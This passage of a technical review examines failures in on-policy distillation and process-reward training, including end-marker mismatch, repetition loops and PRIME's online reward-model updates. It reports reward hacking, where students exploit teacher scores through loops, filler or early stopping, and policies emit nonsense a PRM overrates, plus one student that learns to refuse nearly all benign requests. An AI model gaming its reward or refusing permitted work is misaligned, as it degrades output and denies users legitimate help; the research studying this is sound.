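Suppose the student has finished its answer and gives its own end marker a probability of 0.8. If the teacher gives that marker 0.001, because it would end the response with the other one, the log-ratio is −6.7. Training then makes the student less likely to stop, even though the teacher would also stop at that point. The student is unlikely to learn the teacher's marker instead, because it gives that marker a probability of about $10^{-11}$ and so almost never samples it. In the experiment, the student's probability for its own marker fell from roughly 0.8 to nearly zero, and its responses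 grew to the length limit. In one response, the correct answer appeared after 1,094 tokens, and the student then repeated its "Final Answer" block 704 times.

Yang, Yu and colleagues tried four fixes.

| Fix | Effect on length |
|---|---|
| Stop generation at either marker | Almost none |
| Move the teacher's probability for every end marker onto the student's marker | Stays much closer to the teacher's |
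| Add up the probabilities of all end markers in both models and treat them as one "stop" action | Stays much closer to the teacher's |
| Move the teacher's probability as above, and bar the student from using any other end marker | Stays much closer to the teacher's |

The first fix fails because it affects only the point at which the program stops generating. The student still almost never samples the teacher's marker, and its own marker still gets the penalty. The other three fixes remove the penalty.

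The third fix also shortened responses with Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, though the Llama student's responses were still much longer than its teacher's. It had little effect on accuracy in these families. The base and conversational versions of Gemma are configured with the same set of end markers but tend to produce different ones, so comparing their configuration files would not reveal the problem.

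Another check used K2-Horizon, a model whose developers released checkpoints from several stages of training. Students that started from middle or late checkpoints already favoured the teacher's marker. They distilled without collapse, and the fix made hardly any difference.

#### Which explanation fits the Qwen3 collapse?

The end-marker fixes prevented most of the growth in length without changing how Qwen3-4B scores repetitive text. This is good evidence that the end-marker mismatch triggered the collapse in this pair. Cui, Yan and colleagues' fine-tuned student model also fits this explanation, since supervised fine-tuning on conversational data usually teaches the conversational end marker.

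The mismatch in end markers may not be the whole explanation. Yang, Yu and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a tenth of that in the other experiment, so a slower collapse might not have shown up in their 200 steps. The mismatch alone also does not easily explain why ignoring cut-off responses helped. The remaining responses ended by themselves, and any that ended with the student's marker still carried the penalty. The run might have recovered because some of them ended with the teacher's marker, but Cui, Yan and colleagues did not examine end markers.

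The two explanations can also work together. A student that can no longer end its response has to keep writing after its answer, and it is penalized very little for predictable repetition. One of the top-scoring responses from before training supports a separate role for repetition. It repeated a meaningless string for 6,465 tokens and then ended before reaching the limit, so a missing end marker can't explain its high score.

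### Loops that begin after stable training

A mismatch in end markers should harm training from the first steps. *Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later collapse in three pairs of mathematical models. Every student was fine-tuned on 33,000 worked solutions before distillation. At first, accuracy improved and repetition was close to zero. Then, within about 30 steps, nearly every response ran to the length limit, the share with highly repetitive endings jumped to between 30 and 60 per cent, and accuracy on held-out problems dropped sharply.

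The average log-ratio rose at the same moment, as one would expect from exploitation. Luo and colleagues also found that, after the collapse, repetitive tokens made up about 30 per cent of the text and received four to nine times the average advantage of other tokens.

A loop can earn a positive score even though the average reward at each position can't exceed zero. Suppose that inside a loop the student repeats the phrase with probability 0.95 and the teacher with probability 0.999. Each repeat earns log(0.999/0.95), or +0.05. If a single other token has the remaining probability in both models, choosing it earns log(0.001/0.05), or −3.9. Weighted by the student's probabilities, the average is −0.15. Because repeating is rewarded and leaving the loop is penalized, training raises the student's probability of repeating until it matches the teacher's.

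This calculation contains no estimation error, because the teacher does predict more repetition when given a page of it. The teacher rarely produces such a page itself, so this behaviour has little effect on its own output but a large effect on a student that often produces one. Luo and colleagues describe a resulting feedback loop in which more repetition in the rollouts gives repetitive tokens more influence on the next update.

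The example does not explain how loops begin, because with immediate rewards, the first repeat gets no credit for the low-penalty tokens that follow. Shared weights are a plausible explanation, since an update that makes repetition more likely late in a response can also make it more likely early on. Long response limits also give loops room to develop. For the smallest student, about half the training rollouts were already reaching the limit during the stable phase.

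Other runs suggest that late collapse can happen even when the student and teacher use the same end marker. The K2-Horizon student that started from the pretrained checkpoint learned the teacher's marker but later stopped using either one, and almost all its responses ran to the limit. The third fix slowed this but did not prevent it. Yang, Yu and colleagues do not identify the cause. Wang and colleagues report a similar increase when a teacher based on Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B. That student had already had conversational training, so it probably used the same end marker as its teacher.

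#### How much the remedies help

Luo and colleagues combined a KL penalty for moving away from the starting student with ordinary supervised training on a complete worked solution for each prompt, added to the training batch. With the 1.5-billion-parameter student and the DeepSeek teacher, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 28.0 per cent with plain distillation, 29.7 with the penalty alone and 35.7 with both remedies. Repetition stayed near zero in one of the two student-teacher pairs they tracked and rose slightly towards the end in the other.

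The worked solutions probably do more than prevent loops. Supervised training on such solutions, without distillation, reached 31.9 per cent with this student, which beats plain distillation. Luo and colleagues did not test the added solutions without the KL penalty, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of stability from that of better training data. The penalty alone changes only the objective, so its 1.7-point gain is a cleaner estimate of the benefit of constraining the student.

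### Filler and the average score

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation based on length. They argue that trainers in effect optimise the average log-ratio of a response, which a student can improve by changing the number of tokens. In a made-up example, a wrong solution opens with 20 tokens that score +0.1 each, followed by 180 tokens of bad reasoning that score −0.2 each. Filler tokens score −0.005 each.

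| Response | Tokens | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening and wrong reasoning | 200 | −34 | −0.17 |
| The same, plus 1,800 tokens of filler | 2,000 | −43 | −0.02 |
| Opening only | 20 | +2 | +0.10 |

Filler brings the average close to zero without correcting anything. Stopping after a safe opening such as "We are given the problem" scores even higher. Wang and colleagues saw both patterns in their runs. In some runs, responses became much longer and the average advantage kept rising while accuracy fell. In another, the student ended up writing only very short, safe responses, which also scored well.

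In the table, filler improves the average log-ratio but makes the total worse, so a trainer who summed the log-ratios instead of averaging them would remove the incentive to add filler. Stopping early improves both the average and the total, so summing would not remove the incentive to do it.

The argument also assumes that training pushes the student to improve the average. But Wang and colleagues also use immediate rewards, so the choice to add filler gets no credit for improving it. Length can still distort such updates if the trainer averages the loss within each response, as Cui, Yan and colleagues did. The 1,800 filler tokens would then cut the weight of each original token, and so the penalty for the bad reasoning, to a tenth. This distortion comes from how the trainer combines the scores and would occur even with a perfect teacher.

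A rising average advantage is weak evidence of exploitation. If responses grow longer for another reason, such as a missing end marker, the extra text is usually predictable, and including it raises the average.

#### Limiting extreme scores

Wang and colleagues propose two remedies that limit the size of individual scores without changing the averaging. One clips each log-ratio to a fixed range. The other replaces a log-ratio $x$ with $\text{sign}(x)\log(1+|x|)$, which hardly changes small values but shrinks large ones. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two teachers that had been trained with reinforcement learning, and averaged accuracy over seven maths benchmarks.

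| Teacher | Plain distillation | Clipped | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 28.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| 4 billion parameters | 26.7 | 28.1 | 26.8 |

The gains from clipping are modest, between 0.1 and 2.3 points. Clipping also kept responses shorter with the larger teacher. Part of the benefit may come from its effect on the end marker, since these runs pair a base student with conversational teachers. Limiting extreme scores would soften a penalty like the −6.7 in the earlier example, so the student would take longer to lose its ability to stop. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

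Wang and colleagues also propose a simple check on a teacher, which subtracts the average log-ratio of incorrect responses from that of correct ones. A negative difference means that the teacher scores incorrect responses higher on average. The difference stayed negative for the stronger 4-billion-parameter teacher on the base student's responses. For the smaller teacher, which produced the better student, it started negative and became positive during training. Developers can run this check, or the similar ten-group ranking of Cui, Yan and colleagues, before a long training run. It is less clear how bad the stronger teacher was, because Wang and colleagues describe its student as stuck near 2 per cent on AIME 2025 with clipping, but their main results list 13.5 per cent for the same combination.

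### What changes when later tokens count

So far, every update has used immediate rewards. If each token also gets credit for the log-ratios that follow it, the student minimises its divergence from the teacher over whole responses. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, prove that this version has what they call a future agreement bias. Its update for the next token $v$ is the same as an immediate update towards an altered teacher:

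$$\bar\pi_T(v) \propto \pi_T(v)\, e^{-D(v)}$$

Here $D(v)$ is the KL divergence between student and teacher over everything that could come after $v$. Suppose that at a given position the teacher stops with probability 0.01, and that the divergence over the rest of the response would be 10 if it continued (for example, 100 tokens at 0.1 each). Nothing follows the end marker, so $D$ is zero for stopping. The altered teacher then stops with probability above 0.99.

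The same bias favours stock phrases and the loops described earlier, which the student can predict as well as the teacher. It also reverses the order of learning, so the student matches the teacher at later positions first. Meanwhile, it can move towards early tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability.

Strauss and colleagues tested this with benign requests that look harmful. Their teacher, Qwen3-8B, refused 17.5 per cent of them. A Qwen3-1.7B student trained on whole-response divergence refused nearly all of them, while students trained with immediate rewards did not have this problem. Refusals are short and formulaic, so a student that has begun one can match the teacher closely. The objective rewards this easy ending, and the student learns to refuse whether or not the request warrants it, which makes this the clearest case of early stopping as exploitation.

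Immediate rewards avoid that problem but may encourage longer outputs. Yang, Yu and colleagues prove that, of the two updates, the immediate one never raises the end marker's score by more than the other. The difference is the student's probability of stopping times the average divergence still to come. In the example above, if the student also stops with probability 0.01, the difference is about 0.1. They suggest that this difference contributes to the early growth in length that remained after they fixed the end markers. Strauss and colleagues blame the same term for early stopping, so both ways of counting rewards affect length.

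This makes Wang and colleagues' very short responses harder to explain. With immediate rewards, a student learns to stop after the opening only if the teacher assigns a higher probability to stopping there than the student does, and a sound teacher would not. The averaging argument would explain the short responses only if the end marker got credit for the average.

Strauss and colleagues also prove that, under immediate rewards, a student first learns the tokens to which it already gives high probability. This happens because updates under the reverse KL divergence, which the log-ratio minimises, can nearly vanish for tokens that the student rarely produces, as Fang and colleagues pointed out. This explains why the base student could not learn to use an end marker that had a probability of $10^{-11}$. The forward KL divergence, which weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities, does not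 have this weakness. In a test with programming interfaces published after the student's release, the student learned to use them when trained with forward KL but struggled with reverse KL. Forward KL might therefore transfer an end marker too, though Yang, Yu and colleagues did not try it.

### When another reward drowns out the teacher

In *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite case, in which the teacher favours shorter answers. They combined distillation with a verifier's reward and found that the verifier's gradient could be thousands of times larger than the teacher's. They argue that the teacher's pressure towards brevity then no longer affects the student, which keeps rechecking a finished answer because the verifier doesn't penalise this.

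There is little evidence that responses get longer. Jiang and colleagues call their example stylised and report no length measurements for it. The low reward they cite, 0.072, comes from a run with only the verifier, so the teacher's signal can't explain it. Their experiments show that combining the teacher and verifier signals can make training unstable. On grade-school maths problems, a run with both signals collapsed after 221 steps, while one with only the verifier lasted until step 412.

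Still, a teacher can restrain length. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a run in which the teacher was a copy of the student trained for five steps with reinforcement learning. Five steps of distillation, with no other reward, cut the average response from 14,070 to 6,132 tokens, while accuracy moved from 84.0 to 85.2 per cent. In *DiffGate* (2026), length settled early in runs with a teacher and grew mainly in runs with only a verifier's reward. The log-ratio to a teacher therefore does not inherently reward long text. A student that starts close to its teacher and ends responses in the same way tends to move towards the teacher's length.

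### Telling the causes apart

The best way to identify a cause is to keep the teacher and change one other thing. The end-marker fixes do this for formatting, and they make mismatched end markers the most likely cause when a base student learns from a conversational teacher and its outputs lengthen early and steadily. *SimpleOPD* (2026) also suggests this. Its students, including a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, produced longer and more repetitive text during distillation. One remedy was to leave special tokens out of the training signal. The other was a KL penalty towards a reference student, so the end markers may not have been the whole problem.

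*SWE-OPD* (2026) compared two ways of turning the teacher's scores into updates while training GLM-4.5-Air to write software. With a loss that compares only a limited number of top-ranked tokens at each position, the model fell into severe repetition even as the loss kept falling. The other method produced no repetition, so the estimator caused the collapse.

The number of updates and the number of responses in each also matter. *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) divided 128 student responses into updates in two ways. After 16 updates on eight responses each, between 38 and 46 of 64 test answers ran to the length limit, compared with 3 before training. After four updates on 32 responses each, the students wrote longer answers but still finished them. The comparison is imperfect because full-precision versions of the students in the second group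 also often ran to the limit. Still, the large difference between two ways of dividing the same amount of data indicates that the failure doesn't depend only on what the teacher rewards.

That leaves two failures that can reasonably be called exploitation. In one, the student refused almost everything because it found endings on which it could easily agree with the teacher. In the other, which Luo and colleagues observed, the student suddenly began repeating itself after a period of healthy training, and the teacher gave higher scores to text that nobody would want. The collapse of Qwen3-1.7B-Base is a mixed case that probably began with the end marker and continued because the teacher tolerated loops. The teacher's weights stayed frozen in all of these experiments, and the remedies that worked changed the student's starting point, its training text, the loss or how the end marker was handled.

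## PRIME's experiment and the case for updating the reward model online

The distillation experiments all kept the teacher fixed. PRIME instead updates the reward model alongside the policy, based on the expectation that any fixed reward model would eventually fail.

### Why a fixed reward model goes out of date

The argument from distribution shift predates log-ratio rewards. As training moves the policy further from the text that the reward model learned on, the model's scores become less reliable. Because training favours high scores, it also pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates.

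Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed online feedback as one remedy. If people keep judging the agent's current behaviour, they can mark down a loophole once the agent starts to use it. But the paper notes that people can correct bad behaviour this way only after it occurs.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games with a learned reward, while a program supplied new preferences based on the game's score. They then froze the reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the learned reward rose while the true score collapsed. Freezing did no comparable harm in the other six games. With online updates, the score drops of this kind were only temporary.

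Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the decline in language models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges and labelled pairs of responses. From these labels they trained explicit reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, optimised policies against them, and checked the results with the large model. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the true score followed

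$$R(d) = d\,(a - c \log d)$$

where $a$ and $c$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = e^{a/c-1}$ and then falls. With the made-up values $a = 0.6$ and $c = 0.2$, it reaches 1.5 at $d = 7.4$ and is back to zero at $d = 20$.

They link the two constants to two kinds of error, noise and distribution shift. If the reward equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, true quality rises only half as much as the reward, but it keeps rising. Noise of this kind therefore can't explain a fall in true quality, which they attribute mainly to distribution shift. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

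Now suppose a developer uses $k$ reward models in turn, each trained on fresh responses and each covering a distance of $d/k$. If the constants stay the same, the total is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - c \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - c \log d + c \log k)$$

In the example, four reward models would move the peak from 7.4 to 30 and raise its height from 1.5 to 5.9. Updating would thus postpone the decline but leave the loss from noise unchanged. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not test this formula, and they expect it to fail when each stretch is very short. PRIME updates its reward model at every step, so the formula is a poor guide to its results.

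These experiments used explicit reward models and had no outcome verifier in the reward. They are good evidence that freezing the reward model is risky, but the risk may be larger or smaller for log-ratio rewards. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also note that performance may level off past a certain distance instead of falling.

Updating a process reward model online seemed impractical. Someone would have to label the steps of new rollouts at every update, and Cui and colleagues estimate that the automatic alternative needs about ten times as many rollouts for each step as scoring whole responses does. An implicit PRM avoids this problem because it needs only the verifier's scores.

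### One step of PRIME

For the main experiment, Cui and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 230,000 worked answers in mathematics, coding and biomedicine. The policy, the implicit PRM and the reference model all start as copies of this fine-tuned model. Each training step runs as follows.

1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 prompts.
2. The outcome verifier marks every response. A maths response gets 1 if its answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, and a program gets the fraction of tests that it passes.
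3. A filter removes prompts on which the policy's accuracy was too high or too low.
4. The implicit PRM and the reference model process the remaining responses. The log-ratio of their probabilities, multiplied by $\beta = 0.05$, is the reward for each token.
5. The PRM trains on the same responses with the cross-entropy loss, using the verifier's marks as labels.
6. The trainer computes one advantage from the verifier's marks and another from the token rewards, each with a baseline taken from the other responses to the same prompt, and adds the two.
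7. The policy trains on the combined advantage with PPO's clipped loss, which limits the size of each update.

At the first step, the PRM and the reference model are identical, so every token reward is zero and the policy learns from the verifier alone. Because each response's token rewards add up to zero, the PRM also gives every response a 50 per cent chance of being correct. The loss then pushes the totals of correct responses up and those of wrong ones down equally. The token rewards matter only as the PRM learns to distinguish this policy's correct responses from its wrong ones.

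The filter keeps problems of medium difficulty and gives the PRM a more balanced mix of right and wrong examples. In a test without process rewards, it also made the training reward much less noisy.

The experiment uses no KL penalty, so only the clipping and the verifier's reward limit how far the policy can exploit a flaw in the PRM. The PRM's learning rate is $10^{-6}$, twice the policy's.

By default, the rewards in step 4 come from the PRM before it trains on the batch. Cui and colleagues also tried recomputing them after step 5. The updated PRM was more accurate on those responses, as expected after training on their marks, but the policy's success during training was about the same. A more accurate PRM therefore did not automatically produce a better policy, which matters for the ablation below.

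### PRIME against the verifier alone

Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with a run that used only the verifier's reward. The table gives the percentage score on each benchmark after 240 steps.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Verifier only | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC | 30.1 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| MATH-500 | 66.2 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 32.7 | 36.4 | 39.3 |
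| OlympiadBench | 29.8 | 35.4 | 40.3 |
| LeetCode | 21.7 | 28.3 | 31.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.8 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| Average, as reported | 28.8 | 36.9 | 41.0 |

PRIME did as well as or better than the verifier-only run on every benchmark, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The paper reports an average of 36.9 for the verifier-only run, which gives PRIME a lead of 4.1 points, but the run's seven individual scores average 38.1. If the individual scores are right, the lead is 2.9 points. The discrepancy appears in both the February 2025 version of the paper and the second version, from September.

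The September version adds evidence that PRIME's lead was not just due to chance. Averaged over 16 attempts per problem, PRIME scored 17.3 on AIME and 49.2 on AMC, while the verifier-only run scored 15.4 and 43.8. PRIME also led by 3.7 per cent when Cui and colleagues trained for 800 steps, and by about 4.4 per cent when they sampled 16 responses per prompt instead of four. Adding PRIME's token rewards to other reinforcement learning algorithms raised the 240-step average by 1.8 points for REINFORCE, 1.7 for GRPO and 3.6 for PPO.

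The new version also reports that a PRIME step took 680.3 seconds and a verifier-only step 530.7, with nearly all of the difference due to training the PRM. The PRIME step therefore took 28 per cent longer, although the text gives 24 per cent. But PRIME reached the same training reward in 40 per cent as many steps, and so in about half the time.

These results show that an updated log-ratio reward can improve on a verifier alone. Testing whether the updating matters also requires a run with a frozen PRM.

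### The frozen run

Cui and colleagues could not freeze the PRM from the main experiment at its starting point, because it would have given every token zero reward for the whole run. They instead trained another PRM, EurusPRM, from the same fine-tuned model on about 500,000 additional examples, and used it in two runs, one with frozen weights and one with online updates. The comparison also includes the main run, which used the original PRM, and a run with only the verifier, for a total of four runs.

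| PRM at the start | Frozen | Updated online |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the starting policy | Zero reward throughout, the same as verifier only | Best results of the three PRM runs |
| EurusPRM | Accuracy starts high and declines; weakest results of the three | Accuracy improves; better results than the frozen run |

Accuracy is again measured on pairs of one correct and one wrong rollout. Cui and colleagues plot it on a scale from 0.50 to 0.75. They conclude that the frozen PRM had "gradually been overoptimized" and that online updating is essential.

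The experiment is good evidence for the narrower conclusion that, in this setting, updating EurusPRM kept it accurate on the policy's current text and gave a better policy. The size of the benefit is harder to judge, because the paper shows one curve for each run, with no table of final scores and no repeats. The September version states that its ablations ran for fewer steps than the main experiment.

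The experiment also put the frozen PRM at a disadvantage. EurusPRM's training examples came from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, not from the policy, so some distribution shift existed before the policy changed at all. A fairer comparison would train a fresh PRM on the policy's rollouts for, say, 50 steps, then freeze it in one run and keep updating it in another. Cui and colleagues did not run this comparison, and the paper compares frozen and updated versions of only one trained PRM.

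"Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards" offers its main experiment as further evidence for updating the reward model online, on the grounds that the experiment's PRM learned everything online. But if that PRM had been frozen from the start, it would have given every token zero reward, which no policy can exploit. PRIME's lead over the verifier-only run must therefore come from what the policy learned from the PRM's rewards, not from preventing exploitation.

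### Stale scores and exploited scores

A reward model's accuracy can fall even when the policy isn't exploiting it. Suppose a policy stops making arithmetic slips, which the frozen PRM can detect, and its remaining mistakes are wrong assumptions, which the PRM has not learned to detect. The PRM will then rank more pairs wrongly, even though the policy has improved. The filter may add to this effect, since it removes problems the policy has mastered and keeps the ones it still fails.

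This can't be the full explanation, because the updated PRMs became more accurate while their own policies were improving. Training on fresh data evidently helped them score the policies' new text. But this corrects for outdated training data, and it would have raised accuracy whether or not the policies had been exploiting the reward.

The policy can also exploit a PRM without lowering the PRM's accuracy. Suppose a frozen PRM gives a correct response 0.3 and a wrong one 0.1, and it overrates a stock phrase by 0.5. If the policy learns to put the phrase in every response, the totals become 0.8 and 0.6. The responses are no better, but the PRM still ranks the pair correctly. Pairwise accuracy depends only on differences in reward between current rollouts, so an extra reward that every response receives cancels out.

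Ibarz and colleagues could identify exploitation because they plotted the learned reward and the true score together. Cui and colleagues plotted the verifier's reward, test scores and PRM accuracy, but not the implicit reward that the policy received. They also give no response lengths or sample responses from the frozen run, so readers can't tell whether the policy wrote longer text, repeated itself, or favoured particular phrases or tokens to which the reference model assigned low probability.

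*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives examples of what such an inspection can find. When Qwen2.5-7B trained only on the scores of a supervised PRM, it learned to write empty or nonsensical responses that the PRM rated highly. With a PRM trained on machine-generated step labels, these responses disappeared, but the policy still exploited the reward by putting its full solution into a single long step. Neither policy was trained with a verifier, whereas in all of PRIME's runs, including the one with the frozen reward model, a response with a wrong answer received no verifier reward.

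#### Could the PRM have outvoted the verifier?

The verifier was always present, but its influence depends on the size of the PRM's rewards. Under the cross-entropy loss, a PRM that gives a response a 90 per cent chance of being correct assigns it a total reward of log 9, or about 2.2. A response with a 10 per cent chance gets about −2.2. These totals differ by 4.4, while the verifier's rewards for a correct and a wrong maths response differ by only 1. Before baselines are subtracted, a confident PRM can therefore outweigh the verifier several times over, even when the PRM is wrong.

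This suggests another reason why the frozen run did worse. EurusPRM could give large rewards from the first step, before anyone knew how well they suited this policy. The fresh PRM's rewards started at zero and could grow only as it learned from the policy's labeled rollouts. Scaling down EurusPRM's rewards would have tested this explanation, but the paper reports no such run.

Errors in a frozen PRM can change the optimal policy, contrary to an argument added in an appendix to the September version. The appendix describes PRIME's process reward as potential-based shaping, which speeds up learning without changing the optimal policy. If that description were correct, a frozen PRM could do no more than slow a run down. But the token rewards add up to the PRM's total score for the response, $r_\phi(y)$, and PRIME does not subtract this total at the end. With undiscounted returns, the policy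 therefore maximises the verifier's reward plus $r_\phi(y)$, with a further term for length that comes from the baseline.

One of PRIME's own comparisons gives an idea of how much that total contributes. Write $r_o(y)$ for the verifier's reward and $v(y_{<t})$ for the sum of the token rewards before position $t$. Cui and colleagues tried the PRM in two roles, as a baseline and as a reward, which give these advantages:

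$$A_t = r_o(y) - v(y_{<t}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_t = r_o(y) + r_\phi(y) - v(y_{<t})$$

The second formula is the usual sum of the token rewards still to come, written differently, and it differs from the first only by the PRM's total, $r_\phi(y)$. After 240 steps, the average score was 36.0 with the verifier alone, 36.6 with the PRM as a baseline and 37.8 with the PRM as a reward. So about two thirds of the gain came from adding the total, which is the part a policy could exploit. The differences are small and come from single runs, but RTO, by contrast, kept its gain when Zhong and colleagues subtracted the log-ratio total at the end. A developer who removed the total from PRIME to make it safer might lose more than RTO did.

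### Why the pretrained PRM did worse even with updates

The fresh PRM did much better than an updated EurusPRM, even though both trained on the policy's latest rollouts with the same marks and EurusPRM had a head start. This suggests that stale training data was not the only problem. The caption in the first version says that pretrained PRMs hurt performance "in both online and offline settings", while the September caption says only that they hurt it.

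Cui and colleagues conjecture that starting the policy and the PRM from the same model largely avoids distribution shift, because the PRM then trains only on the policy's rollouts. This is plausible, but it implies that online updates did not quickly erase what EurusPRM had learned from other models' text. One possible reason is that the cross-entropy loss corrects only a response's total reward. If EurusPRM ranked a response correctly for the wrong reason, such as phrasing that resembled Llama's good solutions, the loss would do little to move the credit to other tokens.

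The choice of starting point may therefore matter as much as the updating. The paper's main recipe differs from the frozen run in both respects, so comparing the two overstates the benefit of updating. The proper comparison is between the frozen and updated EurusPRM, for which the paper reports only that the updated run did better.

Two other experiments in the paper changed the reward model and made little difference. One replaced the fixed reference model's probabilities in the denominator of the log-ratio with the policy's recent probabilities. As in distillation, a token's reward then shrinks as the policy uses it more, so this version should better discourage the overuse of rare tokens. The verifier's training reward was similar with both denominators, which is weak evidence that overuse of rare tokens was not hurting the standard version much.

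The other experiment varied the PRM's size. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PRMs of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to average scores of 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that larger frozen reward models were more robust to optimisation. PRIME's scores showed no such trend, which could mean that online updating makes up for a small model's weaknesses, or that the verifier's reward was enough to guide every run regardless of the PRM.

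### From "helped" to "necessary"

Cui and colleagues write that online learning works by "fundamentally mitigating reward hacking", but supporting that claim requires measuring reward hacking, which their ablation doesn't do. The evidence that updating helped EurusPRM is reasonable, if thin. To establish that updating is necessary, they would have to show that well-chosen frozen PRMs also fail, and a single PRM trained on other models' text can't show that. The frozen log-ratio in RTO is a counterexample to any general claim of necessity, at least for short runs anchored by an explicit reward model.

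Experiments that measured both the learned reward and true quality suggest a more modest benefit. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi trained small policies (410 million parameters) over four rounds. At the start of each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model judged the latest policy's responses, and they trained a new explicit reward model on these preferences. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive score even far from it. The gains shrank after the third round, and some exploitation remained.

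Two of their choices bear on PRIME. Training each reward model on all the preferences collected so far worked better than training it on only the newest ones. When they continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, a policy that had already exploited its reward model recovered poorly. In runs that always continued from the last policy, with each reward model trained on a sample of preferences from all rounds so far, the average true score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

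PRIME trains its PRM on the newest rollouts only and never restarts its policy. It is only loosely comparable to the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, who trained the policy for 6,000 steps between reward model updates and started each reward model afresh. PRIME's PRM keeps its weights and receives new labels at every step. Updating it this often should keep the policy from going far wrong. But if a PRIME run did go wrong, new labels might fix the reward model without fixing the policy.

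## Later experiments on when online updating helps and when it fails

In Cui and colleagues' ablation, reward models that trained on fresh rollouts became more accurate. Gao and colleagues made a similar comparison with a different kind of implicit reward model. At first, online updates lowered its accuracy towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than one trained with a frozen reward model. Rebalancing the correct and incorrect rollouts solved the problem.

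### Training every prefix towards the outcome

An ordinary implicit PRM learns from the total score of a finished response, which leaves the division among tokens open. Gao and colleagues' prefix-value model learns from every prefix, meaning the text up to each token. The score of a prefix is its average log-ratio so far:

$$\bar v(t) = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}$$

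Every prefix of a correct response gets the label $l = 1$, and every prefix of an incorrect one gets $l = 0$. The loss for a response of $T$ tokens is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\, l \log \sigma\big(\bar v(t) - m\big) + (1-l)\log\big(1 - \sigma(\bar v(t) + m)\big)\Big]$$

The loss pushes the scores of correct responses above the margin $m$ and those of incorrect ones below $-m$. Gao and colleagues set $m$ to 5 and $\beta$ to 10.

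Suppose one rollout in the pens example ends in "84" and another starts the same way but ends in "74". The prefix "So 7 × 12 =" then appears once with each label, and its loss is lowest at a score of zero. A reward model that put all its reward on "So" would have a higher loss on every shared prefix, so training favors placing the reward on the last token instead. Over many rollouts, a prefix's score comes to reflect how often the policy finishes it correctly. The labels are noisy, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, because a prefix that contains a mistake counts as correct if the policy still reaches the right answer.

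The right score for a prefix also depends on the policy. If the starting policy completes a half-written solution correctly 20 per cent of the time and the trained policy does so 60 per cent of the time, the score should rise even though the text is the same. A frozen prefix-value model therefore goes out of date even on text it was trained on, which is a reason to update it online whether or not the policy is exploiting it.

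### Updates that ruined the reward model

The ablation used Llama-3.2-1B. Gao and colleagues first trained the prefix-value model on rollouts from the starting policy, then trained policies in five ways: with the reward model frozen, with plain online updates, with each of two rebalancing methods, and with both. This is a fairer test of freezing than PRIME's, because PRIME's frozen reward model had been trained on other models' text.

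With plain updates, the reward model's accuracy quickly fell towards chance, and the policy performed worse than the one trained with the frozen model. Either rebalancing method alone kept training stable and restored a gain, and using both gave the best result.

The first method changes the weight of each rollout in the loss. If $\mu$ is the share of correct rollouts for a prompt, each correct rollout gets the weight $1 - \mu$ and each incorrect one gets $\mu$. When three out of four rollouts are correct, the three have a combined weight of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, the same as the incorrect one.

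The second method adds the prompt's log-odds of success, $\log(\mu/(1-\mu))$, to the score inside the loss. For three correct rollouts out of four, this is log 3, or 1.10. These are the odds a reward model would predict from the prompt alone. Without the correction, the reward model can lower its loss by learning which prompts are easy. That doesn't help a policy that compares responses to the same prompt. Adding the log-odds supplies that information, so the reward model has to learn what distinguishes the responses.

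With a margin of 5, however, the second method hardly balances the two classes at the start. At a score of zero, the loss pushes each correct response up with a strength of 0.98 and each incorrect one down with a strength of 1.00, so three correct responses still outweigh one incorrect response by almost three to one. The method's benefit may come mainly from prompts whose rollouts all have the same label. If all four are wrong, $\mu$ is 0 and the log-odds are minus infinity, which reduces the loss on those rollouts to zero (or close to it, if the code caps the value). The weighting method also gives these rollouts a weight of zero.

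#### Had PRIME's filter already done this?

PRIME removes such prompts before it trains anything. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same filter and gives its limits as 20 and 80 per cent correct. With four rollouts per prompt, only prompts with one, two or three correct rollouts pass, so the ratio between correct and incorrect rollouts never exceeds three to one in either direction.

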